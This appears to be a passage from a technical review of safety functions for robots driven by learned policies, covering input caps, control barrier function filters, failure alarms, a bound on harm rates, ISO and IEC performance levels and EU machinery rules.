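In the simulated robot's tests, collisions had occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. O'Brien and colleagues subtracted a 0.5-inch margin and capped the goal distance given to the network at 37.97 inches. If the real goal was 45 inches away, the network received 37.97, but the robot still had to reach 45 inches to succeed. The researchers then ran 100,000 new scenarios drawn from the testing conditions.

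| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

Harmful failures almost disappeared, and the success rate rose by nearly 5 points. If the cap left the other runs unchanged, about nine in ten of the prevented collisions became successes and the rest became task failures.

The robot succeeded more often with the cap because the network tended to make it wait for the obstacle and then move as far forward as it could. When the goal was distant, the robot sometimes advanced too early. The cap made distant goals appear nearer, so the robot waited, then moved past the capped goal and usually reached the real one.

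O'Brien and colleagues call this result surprising and don't expect safety functions to increase success in general. A robot that stopped exactly at the goal it was given would have missed every real goal beyond 37.97 inches. Those goals made up 24% of the tests, so its success rate could not have exceeded 76%.

The cap is also less direct than a relief valve, which acts on the pressure itself. The cap changes one of the network's inputs, and the network still controls when the robot enters the obstacle's path. If engineers retrained the network and the new version caused collisions when the goal was 30 inches away, the cap would not prevent them. A function that held the robot at 20 inches until a sensor confirmed that the obstacle had passed would protect against any version of the network, provided the sensor worked.

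### What the factor of 700 covers

O'Brien and colleagues report that the cap reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700. The rates in the table give a ratio of about 780, but that ratio is based on only about seven collisions in 100,000 runs. The exact 95% interval for a count of seven is 2.8 to 14.4, so the true factor could be from about 380 to 1,950. Even a factor of 380 would be a large improvement. They measured the reduction on new scenarios, so the result does not come from fitting the cap to the test runs.

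However, the factor applies only to the testing conditions. The seven remaining collisions occurred where the goal distance and the obstacle speed were both near their maximum. The cell with goals of 45 to 50 inches and speeds of 9 to 10 inches per second holds 1% of the tests, or about 1,000 runs. If all seven collisions were in that cell, its collision rate would be about 0.7%. A workplace with only such scenarios would then see 100 times the published rate of harm, or about one collision every four hours of continuous 100-second runs.

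An engineer can use the reweighting method to predict how often a policy and its safety function together will cause harm, by treating the two as one system and measuring its harmful rate in each cell. O'Brien and colleagues suggest designing different safety functions for different operating conditions, which may be easier than retraining the network for each. They also expect that a computer could learn a safety function instead of a person writing it. A learned function would have to pass its own tests, which would raise the same difficulties as testing the policy.

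### Rejecting images that the network often gets wrong

For image recognition, O'Brien built a safety function from the map of the network's embedding. If the network failed on more than half the test images in a leaf of the map's decision tree, the safety function rejects every new image that reaches that leaf, and the network gives no answer. The safety function accepts images outside the tested region.

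She compared this rule with keeping every answer and with rejecting the same number of images, chosen by lowest confidence score. She measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that are accepted. The rule beat both alternatives in 5 of the 15 cases and did worse than both in the other 10. The table shows its largest gain and its largest loss among the animal tasks.

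| | Keep all answers | Reject low confidence | Reject by leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, DenseNet (wrong on 41% of images) | 0.741 | 0.646 | 0.822 |
| Animals by day and night, AlexNet (wrong on 20%) | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.867 |

The rule helped mainly when the network performed badly. It beat both alternatives in four of the six cases where the network was wrong on at least 15% of images. The two exceptions were animal tasks with large shifts. O'Brien attributes most of the failures in those tasks to images outside the tested region, which the rule accepts. Rejecting these images would be more cautious but would discard some correct answers.

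The F1 score counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, so these results don't show how much harm the rule prevents. Rejecting a picture also requires a safe alternative. A clinic can send the picture to a dermatologist, but a moving car still has to do something when its pedestrian detector gives no answer.

### How the bound works

A safety function can limit harm even if nobody can predict the policy well. For a single run of the robot, let:

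- h be the probability that the policy gives a hazardous command, meaning one that would cause harm if nothing intervened;
- m be the probability that the safety function fails to prevent the harm when this happens;
- c be the probability that the safety function itself causes harm;
- u be the probability of harm of a kind that the function doesn't cover.

Any harmful run must fall under at least one of these headings, so

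Harmful Undependability ≤ h · m + c + u

The sign is "at most" because a run can fall under more than one heading.

Suppose a robot does 60 tasks an hour and its policy gives a hazardous command in 5.47% of them, the rate at which the simulated robot collided without the cap. The policy then gives about 3.3 hazardous commands an hour. If the factory accepts one harmful failure per million hours, and c and u are zero, the safety function can miss only about 3 in 10 million hazardous commands. The cap on the simulated robot's goal missed about one in 780, so its miss rate would have to be about 4,000 times lower.

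A new workplace can raise h, and the engineer may not know by how much. The cautious choice is to set h to 1, which treats every task as if it included a hazardous command and so assumes nothing about the policy. The permitted miss rate then falls to about 1.7 in 100 million, which is only 18 times stricter than before. Even a perfect prediction of the policy's behaviour would therefore relax the requirement on this function by no more than a factor of 18.

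The miss rate m counts every case in which the sensor fails to detect the hazard, the function does not respond before the harm occurs, or the machine cannot reach a safe state. If a function recognises every hand in the robot's path but always responds half a second after the robot reaches the hand, its miss rate is 100%.

False alarms matter for c. Suppose one in a million sudden stops makes the robot fling its load at someone. If the function needlessly stops the robot ten times an hour, false alarms alone cause ten harmful failures per million hours, which is ten times the factory's limit, even if the function never misses a hazard.

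The last term, u, accounts for harms the safety function does not cover, and is easy to overlook. For example, a function that monitors the distance between the arm and people does not prevent harm from a wrong pill or a pan left on a hot stove. At 60 tasks an hour, uncovered harm in one task in 60 million would use up the whole allowance. The reliability of the bound therefore depends on how well the hazard analysis identified the possible harms.

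Adding a safety function can make the required testing feasible. To show a miss rate of 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, the function has to respond correctly to about 10 million hazardous events in a row. Waiting for the policy to produce them would take 342 years, the same as testing the robot directly for rare harm. But engineers can trigger a simple function on purpose. At one trigger every ten seconds, one test rig would finish in about three years and ten rigs in less than four months. The triggers have to represent the hazards that will occur in use, which is much easier for a pressure switch than for a camera that must recognise people.

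### When one cause defeats both

The miss rate in the bound is the monitor's miss rate while the policy is giving a hazardous command. Measuring it on ordinary scenes can give a much lower figure, because conditions that make the policy fail may also make the monitor fail.

Suppose low sunlight produces glare in 1% of a robot's tasks, and that the policy and the monitor both rely on cameras:

| | No glare (99% of tasks) | Glare (1% of tasks) | All tasks |
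|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gives a hazardous command | 5% | 50% | 5.45% |
| Monitor misses a hazard | 0.01% | 50% | 0.51% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives a harm rate of 0.028%, or one harmful failure every 60 hours at 60 tasks an hour. The true rate is 0.25%, or one every 7 hours, because nearly all the harm comes from the 1% of tasks done in glare, a quarter of which end in harm. Improving the monitor in normal light would barely reduce the harm, but a second sensor that doesn't depend on light, such as a pressure-sensitive mat, could prevent most of it.

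Under TR 5469, engineers should consider how independent the monitor is of the main system if the monitor also contains a learned network. To reduce shared errors, the report recommends using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Different teams alone are not enough, since the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed often failed together.

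Engineers can measure the dependence by testing the monitor on the policy's own failures. If the policy produced 500 hazardous commands in tests and the monitor missed 20 of them, the miss rate to use is 4%, even if the monitor missed only 0.1% of hazards staged in good light. These 500 cases represent only the testing conditions. A site with more glare needs separate cells for glare and normal light.

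### Performance levels

Machinery standards grade a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not act when needed. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), the scale of the general standard IEC 61508. The two scales correspond roughly as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Safety integrity level |
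|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 |

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a grade with Siemens's reference design for an emergency stop. The design's three parts detect the stop request, process it and cut the power. Their rates of dangerous failure are 0.9, 5.0 and 1.45 per billion hours, for a total of 7.35. The design therefore fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours and reaches PL e.

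Engineers calculate the rate from data on the components, such as how many switching cycles a contactor (a heavy-duty power switch) survives, not by running the design for 136 million hours. The design has two contactors, either of which can cut the power, and automatic checks detect at least 99% of their dangerous failures. This calculation works because the parts are simple and other machines use the same ones. No comparable data exist for a neural network trained for one robot.

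The standards also account for failures with a shared cause. The IEC 62061 calculation for the reference design assumes that 10% of dangerous failures disable both channels of a redundant pair at once. If each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, shared causes disable both about once in 10 million hours, however quickly technicians repair single faults. Adding a second channel of the same kind therefore reduces the dangerous failure rate by at most a factor of ten.

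According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025, the part of the industrial robot standard for manufacturers, requires PL d or SIL 2 for the safety functions of most robots. The 2011 edition required this of all robots. The new edition requires only PL b or SIL 1 if the robot's arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The new edition also adds safety functions that limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and one that checks that the robot stays still when it should.

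These requirements don't depend on what chooses the robot's movements. A manufacturer can use a PL d function to limit an arm's speed whether a conventional program or a learned policy controls the arm. But PL d allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. If the policy gives 3.3 hazardous commands an hour, an undetected failure of the function will lead to harm within about 20 minutes on average. So if the allowance is one harmful failure per million hours, a function at the limit of PL d would account for all of it.

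A performance level also doesn't cover a function that works as designed but was designed incorrectly. If a light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one) stands too close to the robot, a person can reach the robot before it stops, even though no component has failed. Such cases add to m or u in the bound, and the engineer has to estimate them separately.

### When stopping is dangerous

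Most safety functions for machines end by cutting the power. This takes some care even for an arm bolted to the floor, because gravity can pull the arm down. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires the arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails. A walking humanoid has no such position because it falls over without power.

Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that picked up a small cube in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety-rated controller sent the stop command to the robot over a wireless link. The command was to stand still and keep its balance, with the power left on.

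The components that act before the command is sent are all certified, and engineers can calculate their failure rates. The last step depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer and has no known rate of dangerous failure. The safety function therefore relies on part of the system it is supposed to protect people from, so Ding and colleagues do not claim any performance level for the complete robot.

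Stopping too abruptly can also cause a fall. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put the foot down, so the stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride. The mechanical stop took 0.3 to 1 second in measurements, while the light curtain responded in 11 milliseconds.

This delay determines how far away the light curtain must be. The standard formula multiplies a person's walking speed, set at 1.6 metres per second, by the total response time, and adds an allowance for reaching through the beams. With Ding and colleagues' worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, the distance is at least 1.8 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter side. If the wireless message takes as long as the system allows before triggering a stop, the response is closer to 1.3 seconds and the distance is 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person,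 which adds to the distance.

The researchers interrupted the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. The method can therefore work, but 12 successes are still consistent with a true fall rate as high as 22%. The researchers left full measurement of stopping distances to a later study.

Existing standards don't cover such robots. According to the proposal for a new one, circulated by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the industrial robot standard doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the service robot standard doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable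 industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US trade group A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the aim was to publish it around May 2028.

Until then, a factory can keep people out of the area where a humanoid could fall, so their safety depends much less on its balance. But keeping people out also removes most of the advantage of a robot that can work beside them.

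### Rules for learned safety functions

A simple safety function can't recognise every hazard. A light curtain detects that something has broken a beam, but it can't distinguish a person from a box, so designers may want to use a learned network in the safety function itself. They would then have to predict how the network meant to provide the protection will perform in new conditions.

TR 5469 sorts the uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. A network that makes the safety function's decisions is in the most demanding group. A network outside the safety function that affects how often that function has to act is in a less demanding group, which seems to include a policy with an external safety function. TR 5469 also divides AI technologies into three classes. Existing standards fully cover the first class and partly cover the second, which needs additional methods. For the third,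 no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep networks are likely to fall into the second or third class, so a designer can't assume that a learned safety function can be certified.

The technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance but sets no requirements, and its catalogue entry still lists it as current. A specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

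The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, makes a similar distinction. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessment. One covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists a companion category for machines with such a system built in. A learned policy with a conventional safety function around it would not fall into either category merely because it is learned.

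The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could mean only networks that continue to learn in use, but Intertek argues that it also covers networks that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour still results from training. Intertek sells testing services and would benefit from this broader reading. There is also a technical basis for it, since a fixed network can be as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

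The AI Act would have added its own technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July to avoid duplicate rules. Further legislation will now add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation and must apply by August 2, 2028, according to the text quoted in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In the meantime, manufacturers can show compliance by following standards recognised under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full.

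The July law also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for automation or better performance don't qualify. A camera network that stops the robot when it detects a person would qualify, while a policy that only picks up parts would not, even if it sometimes swings the arm toward someone. This division makes sense if an independent safety function limits the harm the policy can cause. It leaves a gap if the manufacturer relies on the policy itself to avoid people but describes its purpose as automation.

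## Safety filters and failure alarms on current manipulation policies

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes only the unsafe ones, so the robot can keep working. A light curtain stops the whole robot, which is impractical for an arm that has to reach between a milk carton and a wine bottle. A failure alarm estimates during the run whether the policy is about to fail, without changing its actions. Researchers have tested both filters and alarms on π0.5 and similar policies, mostly in simulation.

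### How a control barrier function works

Most of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a safety margin h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a gripper that must stay at least 0.10 metres from an obstacle,

h = distance − 0.10

The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Suppose the gripper is 0.30 metres away, so the margin h is 0.20 metres, and α is 1 per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 0.20 metres per second. At a distance of 0.20 metres the limit is 0.10 metres per second, and at 0.10 metres it is zero. A gripper that always moves at the limit is still 1 centimetre short of the 0.10-metre line after three seconds and never crosses it. A larger α allows a faster approach but requires harder braking near the obstacle.

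Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the limit on h

If the policy outputs a velocity of 0.15 metres per second towards the obstacle, the filter passes the action unchanged. If the policy outputs 0.50 towards the obstacle and 0.30 sideways, the filter cuts the 0.50 to 0.20 and does not change the sideways velocity. Each further obstacle adds another condition.

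An obstacle moving toward the gripper uses up part of the allowance. If a hand approaches at 0.15 metres per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.05. If the hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the gripper must retreat at 0.80 or faster. If the arm cannot move that fast, no available action meets the condition, and the filter needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

### What a 5-centimetre error does

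The proof that h stays above zero assumes that the measured distance is correct. Suppose a camera overestimates it by 5 centimetres. At a measured distance of 0.30 metres, the true distance is 0.25 metres, so the filter allows 0.20 metres per second when the limit should be 0.15. If the gripper keeps approaching, the filter holds it at a measured distance of 0.10 metres, where the true distance is 0.05 metres. This breaks the 10-centimetre guarantee but does not cause a collision. If the required gap were only 3 centimetres, the same error would let the gripper hit the obstacle.

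An engineer can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance. Raising the minimum from 0.10 to 0.15 metres keeps the true distance at or above 0.10 metres and lowers the permitted speed at a reported 0.30 metres to 0.15 metres per second. But on a crowded table, the extra 5 centimetres may close the only gap the arm can use. No margin helps if the camera misses the obstacle altogether, because the filter then has no condition to enforce.

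### Three filters on SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters a VLA model's actions with a control barrier function and tests the result on a new benchmark, SafeLIBERO. The benchmark adds everyday objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either next to the target or in the robot's path, for a total of 1,600 runs. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. Other programs locate this object in depth images and enclose it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

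Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. In the tests, 31.1% of runs still had a collision, compared with 82.9% for π0.5 alone. The remaining collisions had causes outside the proof's assumptions. The system sometimes picked the wrong object or misjudged its position. It also discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's measured points as noise, which can make the obstacle look smaller than it is, and it protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

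This filter locates the obstacle only once, at the start of the run, because the vision-language model is too slow to use at every step. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates obstacle positions 20 times a second. The paper reports that one attention head in π0.5, a component that weights some parts of the image more than others, reliably identifies the object the policy is reaching for. The filter treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. The paper also adds a level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the run.

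With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter had collisions in 27% of runs, compared with 21% for a filter that received the exact obstacle position at the start. With moving obstacles, that initial position went out of date and the comparison filter's collision rate rose to 71%, while the attention-guided filter's rate stayed at 27%. But the attention-guided filter relies on the policy to identify the target. If the policy reaches for a glass by mistake, the filter may remove the glass from its list of obstacles, so a single error can make both the policy and the filter fail. Park and colleagues describe their h as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

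The third filter can work without identifying the obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors and calculates h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space. The same equation gives the steady temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. The resulting h is zero on every obstacle surface and positive everywhere between them. The filter applies the condition on h at hundreds of points covering the arm and any object it holds.

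| Filter | How it finds obstacles | What it protects | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA | A vision-language model names one object | Gripper | 82.9%; 31.1% | 57.8%; 67.5% |
| Attention-guided, stationary obstacles | All tracked objects except the target | Gripper | 82.3%; 27.4% | 56.4%; 69.3% |
| Attention-guided, moving obstacles | The same | Gripper | 76.3%; 26.9% | 69.4%; 69.1% |
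| VLPSA | Map of occupied space | Whole arm and held object | 76.9%; 8.8% | 49.1%; 55.5% |

The studies all used π0.5 as the base policy but defined collisions differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Filters often raised success because π0.5 alone tended to knock over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the target. In the longest tasks, however, VLSA lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can lift the gripper to heights that were rare in training, where the policy behaves erratically. A filter can therefore cause distribution shift itself.

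### The same results as three outcomes

Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran VLSA under their own rules and gave it the correct obstacle labels. They also counted how often each system completed the task without a collision. If every collision counts as harm, their figures convert directly into ML Dependability, Task Undependability and Harmful Undependability:

| | Success | Task failure | Harmful failure |
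|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.3% | 4.8% | 76.9% |
| With VLSA | 54.4% | 18.6% | 27.0% |
| With VLPSA | 52.1% | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| With VLPSA, held object unprotected | 38.0% | 38.7% | 23.3% |

The two filters have nearly the same ML Dependability. With VLPSA, the robot has a third as many collisions as with VLSA but fails harmlessly twice as often. Some of these harmless failures happen when the policy keeps trying to pick up an object that the filter prevents it from touching. Others happen when the robot needs to take a long route around an obstacle, because the policy plans only the next few movements. The last row shows that protecting the held object accounts for much of the benefit.

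VLPSA still lets through about one in nine of the collisions that π0.5 would cause. At 60 tasks an hour, a collision rate of 8.8% means about five collisions an hour. The benchmark places obstacles where the robot is likely to hit them, so an ordinary workplace would probably see fewer, but VLPSA is still far less reliable than a function that protects people must be. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the remaining collisions come from obstacles that the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper and errors in how the simulator handles contact.

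The filter also ran on a real arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras. The robot put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. The test shows that the system runs fast enough on real hardware, but two successes are too few to estimate a collision rate. To let the gripper touch the banana and the bowl, the system erases the boxes around them from its map. It could also erase a hand that reaches into one of these boxes.

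### A filter with a stated probability

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a probability of collision instead of assuming perfect geometry. Its filter samples 1,024 combinations of joint angles from a region around the robot's current position, checks each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene, and removes the parts of the region where collisions occur. It repeats this until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of the remaining region would lead to a collision. The filter then uses action masking, which shortens the policy's movement, without changing its direction, so that it ends inside the region. If no region passes the test in time, the robot moves towards the centre of the last one.

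The test is meant to accept a worse region at most 0.5% of the time. The published formula requires about 2,120 samples for this, twice as many as the experiments used, so the 0.5% is only approximate. The guarantee also limits only the fraction of the region's volume that is in collision, so a policy that always heads for the colliding 2% will always collide. Even if each movement had an independent 2% chance of collision, 1,000 movements would almost certainly include at least one collision.

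The measured results were much better than this. A simulated arm with a diffusion policy had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. Without a filter, it was in collision for 31.3% of time steps and succeeded in 73.3% of runs. With X-Safe, these figures were 0.04% and 66.4%. With RAIL, an earlier filter, they were 0.8% and 53.2%.

On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unfiltered policy collided in all 25 runs and the filtered one in none. With so few runs, the filtered policy's true collision rate could still be as high as 11%. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 52% of runs and the filtered one in 44%, a difference of two runs, but successful runs took 97 seconds with the filter and 54 without it. X-Safe needs the position and size of every object. When Beaudin and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position with a camera and treated the obstacle as 2 millimetres larger to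 cover the error, they saw no collisions in another 20 runs.

### Keeping the distance that ISO 10218 requires

Near people, ISO 10218 offers a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down as a person approaches, so that it can always stop before the gap falls below a set distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual speed limit as

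v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w

where w is the person's walking speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time, d is the current distance and C is the minimum. With their values (1.6 metres per second, 2.5 metres per second squared, 0.15 seconds and 0.25 metres), a robot 1 metre from a person may approach at 0.56 metres per second. Within 0.49 metres, it may not approach at all.

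This rule assumes that the person is walking straight at the robot, so the robot often stops for someone who is standing still or walking away. Parma and colleagues instead measure the person's speed and acceleration, predict the smallest gap during an emergency stop, and define h as that gap minus 0.25 metres. In 15,000 seconds of simulated work with recorded human movements, the robot completed 41 laps of its path with the conventional monitor. With a filter that could slow the robot and move it slightly off its path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the planned points. When the filter had no limit on detours, the robot completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

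The gain depends on good predictions of how people move. In a test with a real robot, h sometimes fell below zero while the robot was still moving towards a person, because the person approached quickly and the robot could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a larger minimum distance, which would lose some of the gain. Their robot followed fixed paths, so the results don't show how a learned policy would react to being slowed and pushed aside.

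### The cost of finding hazards in camera images

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, measured how much protection a filter loses when it has to infer object positions from camera images. They trained some filters with exact positions from the simulator and others with images. The filters accept a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates the smallest safety margin that will occur if the robot takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a higher estimate.

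Without a filter, the robot collided in 76% of runs when it moved a block and in 84% when it wiped a table. It placed every block and removed 62% of the dirt.

| Task and filter | Collisions, exact positions | Collisions, images | Task success, exact positions | Task success, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, one filter per object | 48% | 56% | 62% | 54% |
| Moving a block, general filter | 46% | 46% | 60% | 40% |
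| Wiping, one filter per object | 18% | 58% | 15% | 6% |
| Wiping, general filter | 48% | 72% | 9% | 6% |

On the wiping task, using images instead of exact positions raised the collision rate of the specialised filters from 18% to 58%. For the general filter on the block task, the collision rate stayed the same but task success fell. Each figure comes from 50 scenes, so a difference such as 48% against 56% could be due to chance. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that their filters lose spatial detail because they average features across the whole image. The filters given exact positions were also far from safe, so better vision alone would not make the image-based filters safe.

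### Hazards that distance does not capture

A robot can keep a safe distance from everything and still spill coffee on someone's lap. A filter that keeps every held object 2 centimetres from people gives a knife the same clearance as a sponge. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes excessive force, jamming, damage to objects and steps done in an unsafe order among the physical hazards of manipulation. Avoiding a collision can itself cause harm, for example if the filter pulls a full cup sideways to miss a carton and the drink spills.

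An engineer can write a separate margin for some of these hazards. For a full cup, h could be 20 degrees minus the cup's tilt. For contact, h could be a force limit minus the measured force. If the limit is 140 newtons and the gripper is pressing on a surface with 65 newtons, h is 75 newtons. With α at 1 per second, the force may rise by up to 75 newtons per second. If the surface has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the gripper may push forward at up to 1 millimetre per second. On a surface twice as stiff, the same speed would raise the force twice as fast as the filter allows, so the engineer also has to know what the robot is touching. Kim and colleagues surveyed work up to April 2026 and found weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact.

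Other hazards, such as putting a heavy pan on a fragile shelf, have no obvious formula. Tabbara and colleagues instead tested whether vision-language models could recognise violations. They showed eleven models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6%, but it also reported a violation in 64.4% of the images that had none.

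### How a failure alarm sets its threshold

At every step, a failure alarm computes a score for how much the current run resembles a failing one, so it doesn't need a formula for each hazard. When the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or calls a person. The score can use the policy's camera images, its planned movements or its internal features. In 80 simulated runs, Park and colleagues found that a randomly chosen successful run had more early attention on the target than a randomly chosen failed one 93% of the time.

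The threshold usually comes from conformal prediction, which RoboART also uses to find unusual images. Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest of these values. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. With 19 runs, the method cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%.

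Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at each point in a run to the average score of successful runs at that point, plus a margin. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary too much in length for one that changes over time.

### Detection, false alarms and warning time

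*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the recent images are. For the other, the policy generates many possible next movements from the same image, and the score rises if they scatter instead of forming clear groups. The alarm sounds only when both scores exceed their thresholds, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. The researchers tested the alarm on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and changed some scenes to provoke failures.

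| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The best-known result, 91% detection, uses a threshold that the mathematical guarantee does not cover. Using the conformal band keeps the guarantee, but the alarm then misses more failures and sounds later. The false-alarm rate of 16% is above the 1% to 10% limits the researchers set. The guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions, while the tests included changed scenes. The real tasks had only ten calibration runs each, too few to support any limit below 9%. The researchers also used those runs to train the unfamiliarity score.

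Whether a 35% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose it does 60 tasks an hour and fails at three. The sensitive alarm would catch nearly every failure but would also sound in 20 of the 57 successful runs, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. An operator who had to respond every few minutes might soon ignore the alarm.

An alarm at 30% of a run's maximum length is early only if the failure comes later. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the time of each alarm with the time of the failure, which an AI model marked in each video. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses the policy's internal features, as the earlier detector SAFE does. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the signs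 of a coming failure and not its aftermath.

They compared it with several other detectors. STAC, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), measures how much a policy's successive plans disagree. *ActProbe* (2026) checks only the planned movements for warning signs, and *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run separately. The table gives the share of failures detected in time on tasks not used to train the detectors, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random at the start of runs would score 20%.

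| Detector | LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | New skills in simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | 34.9% | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| STAC | 36.4% | 21.5% | Not tested |
| FailureSpot | 36.2% | 19.6% | Not tested |
| ActProbe | 26.7% | 13.6% | Not tested |

VLA-TuG did best in these three comparisons, but on the real robot it was only slightly better than random. The ActProbe paper reported a 9% lead in early detection on unseen tasks, with SAFE as the strongest competitor, but here ActProbe did worse than SAFE. The paper measured earliness against the length of the run instead of the moment of failure, so a detector's rank may depend on how the tester defines a timely alarm.

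An early alarm helps only if the robot's response works. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore returns the robot and policy to saved states and measures what each possible intervention achieves from there. Podolinsky and colleagues showed individual successes, such as pausing the policy and steering the gripper to a mushroom it would have missed, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

### Why a limit on false alarms says nothing about missed failures

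Conformal calibration uses only successful runs, so it does not measure how the score behaves when the policy fails. An alarm that never sounds meets any limit on false alarms but misses every failure. An alarm that sounds at random in 10% of runs also meets a 10% limit, and it misses 90% of failures. Römer's group avoided using failed runs because producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Their guarantee therefore covers only false alarms.

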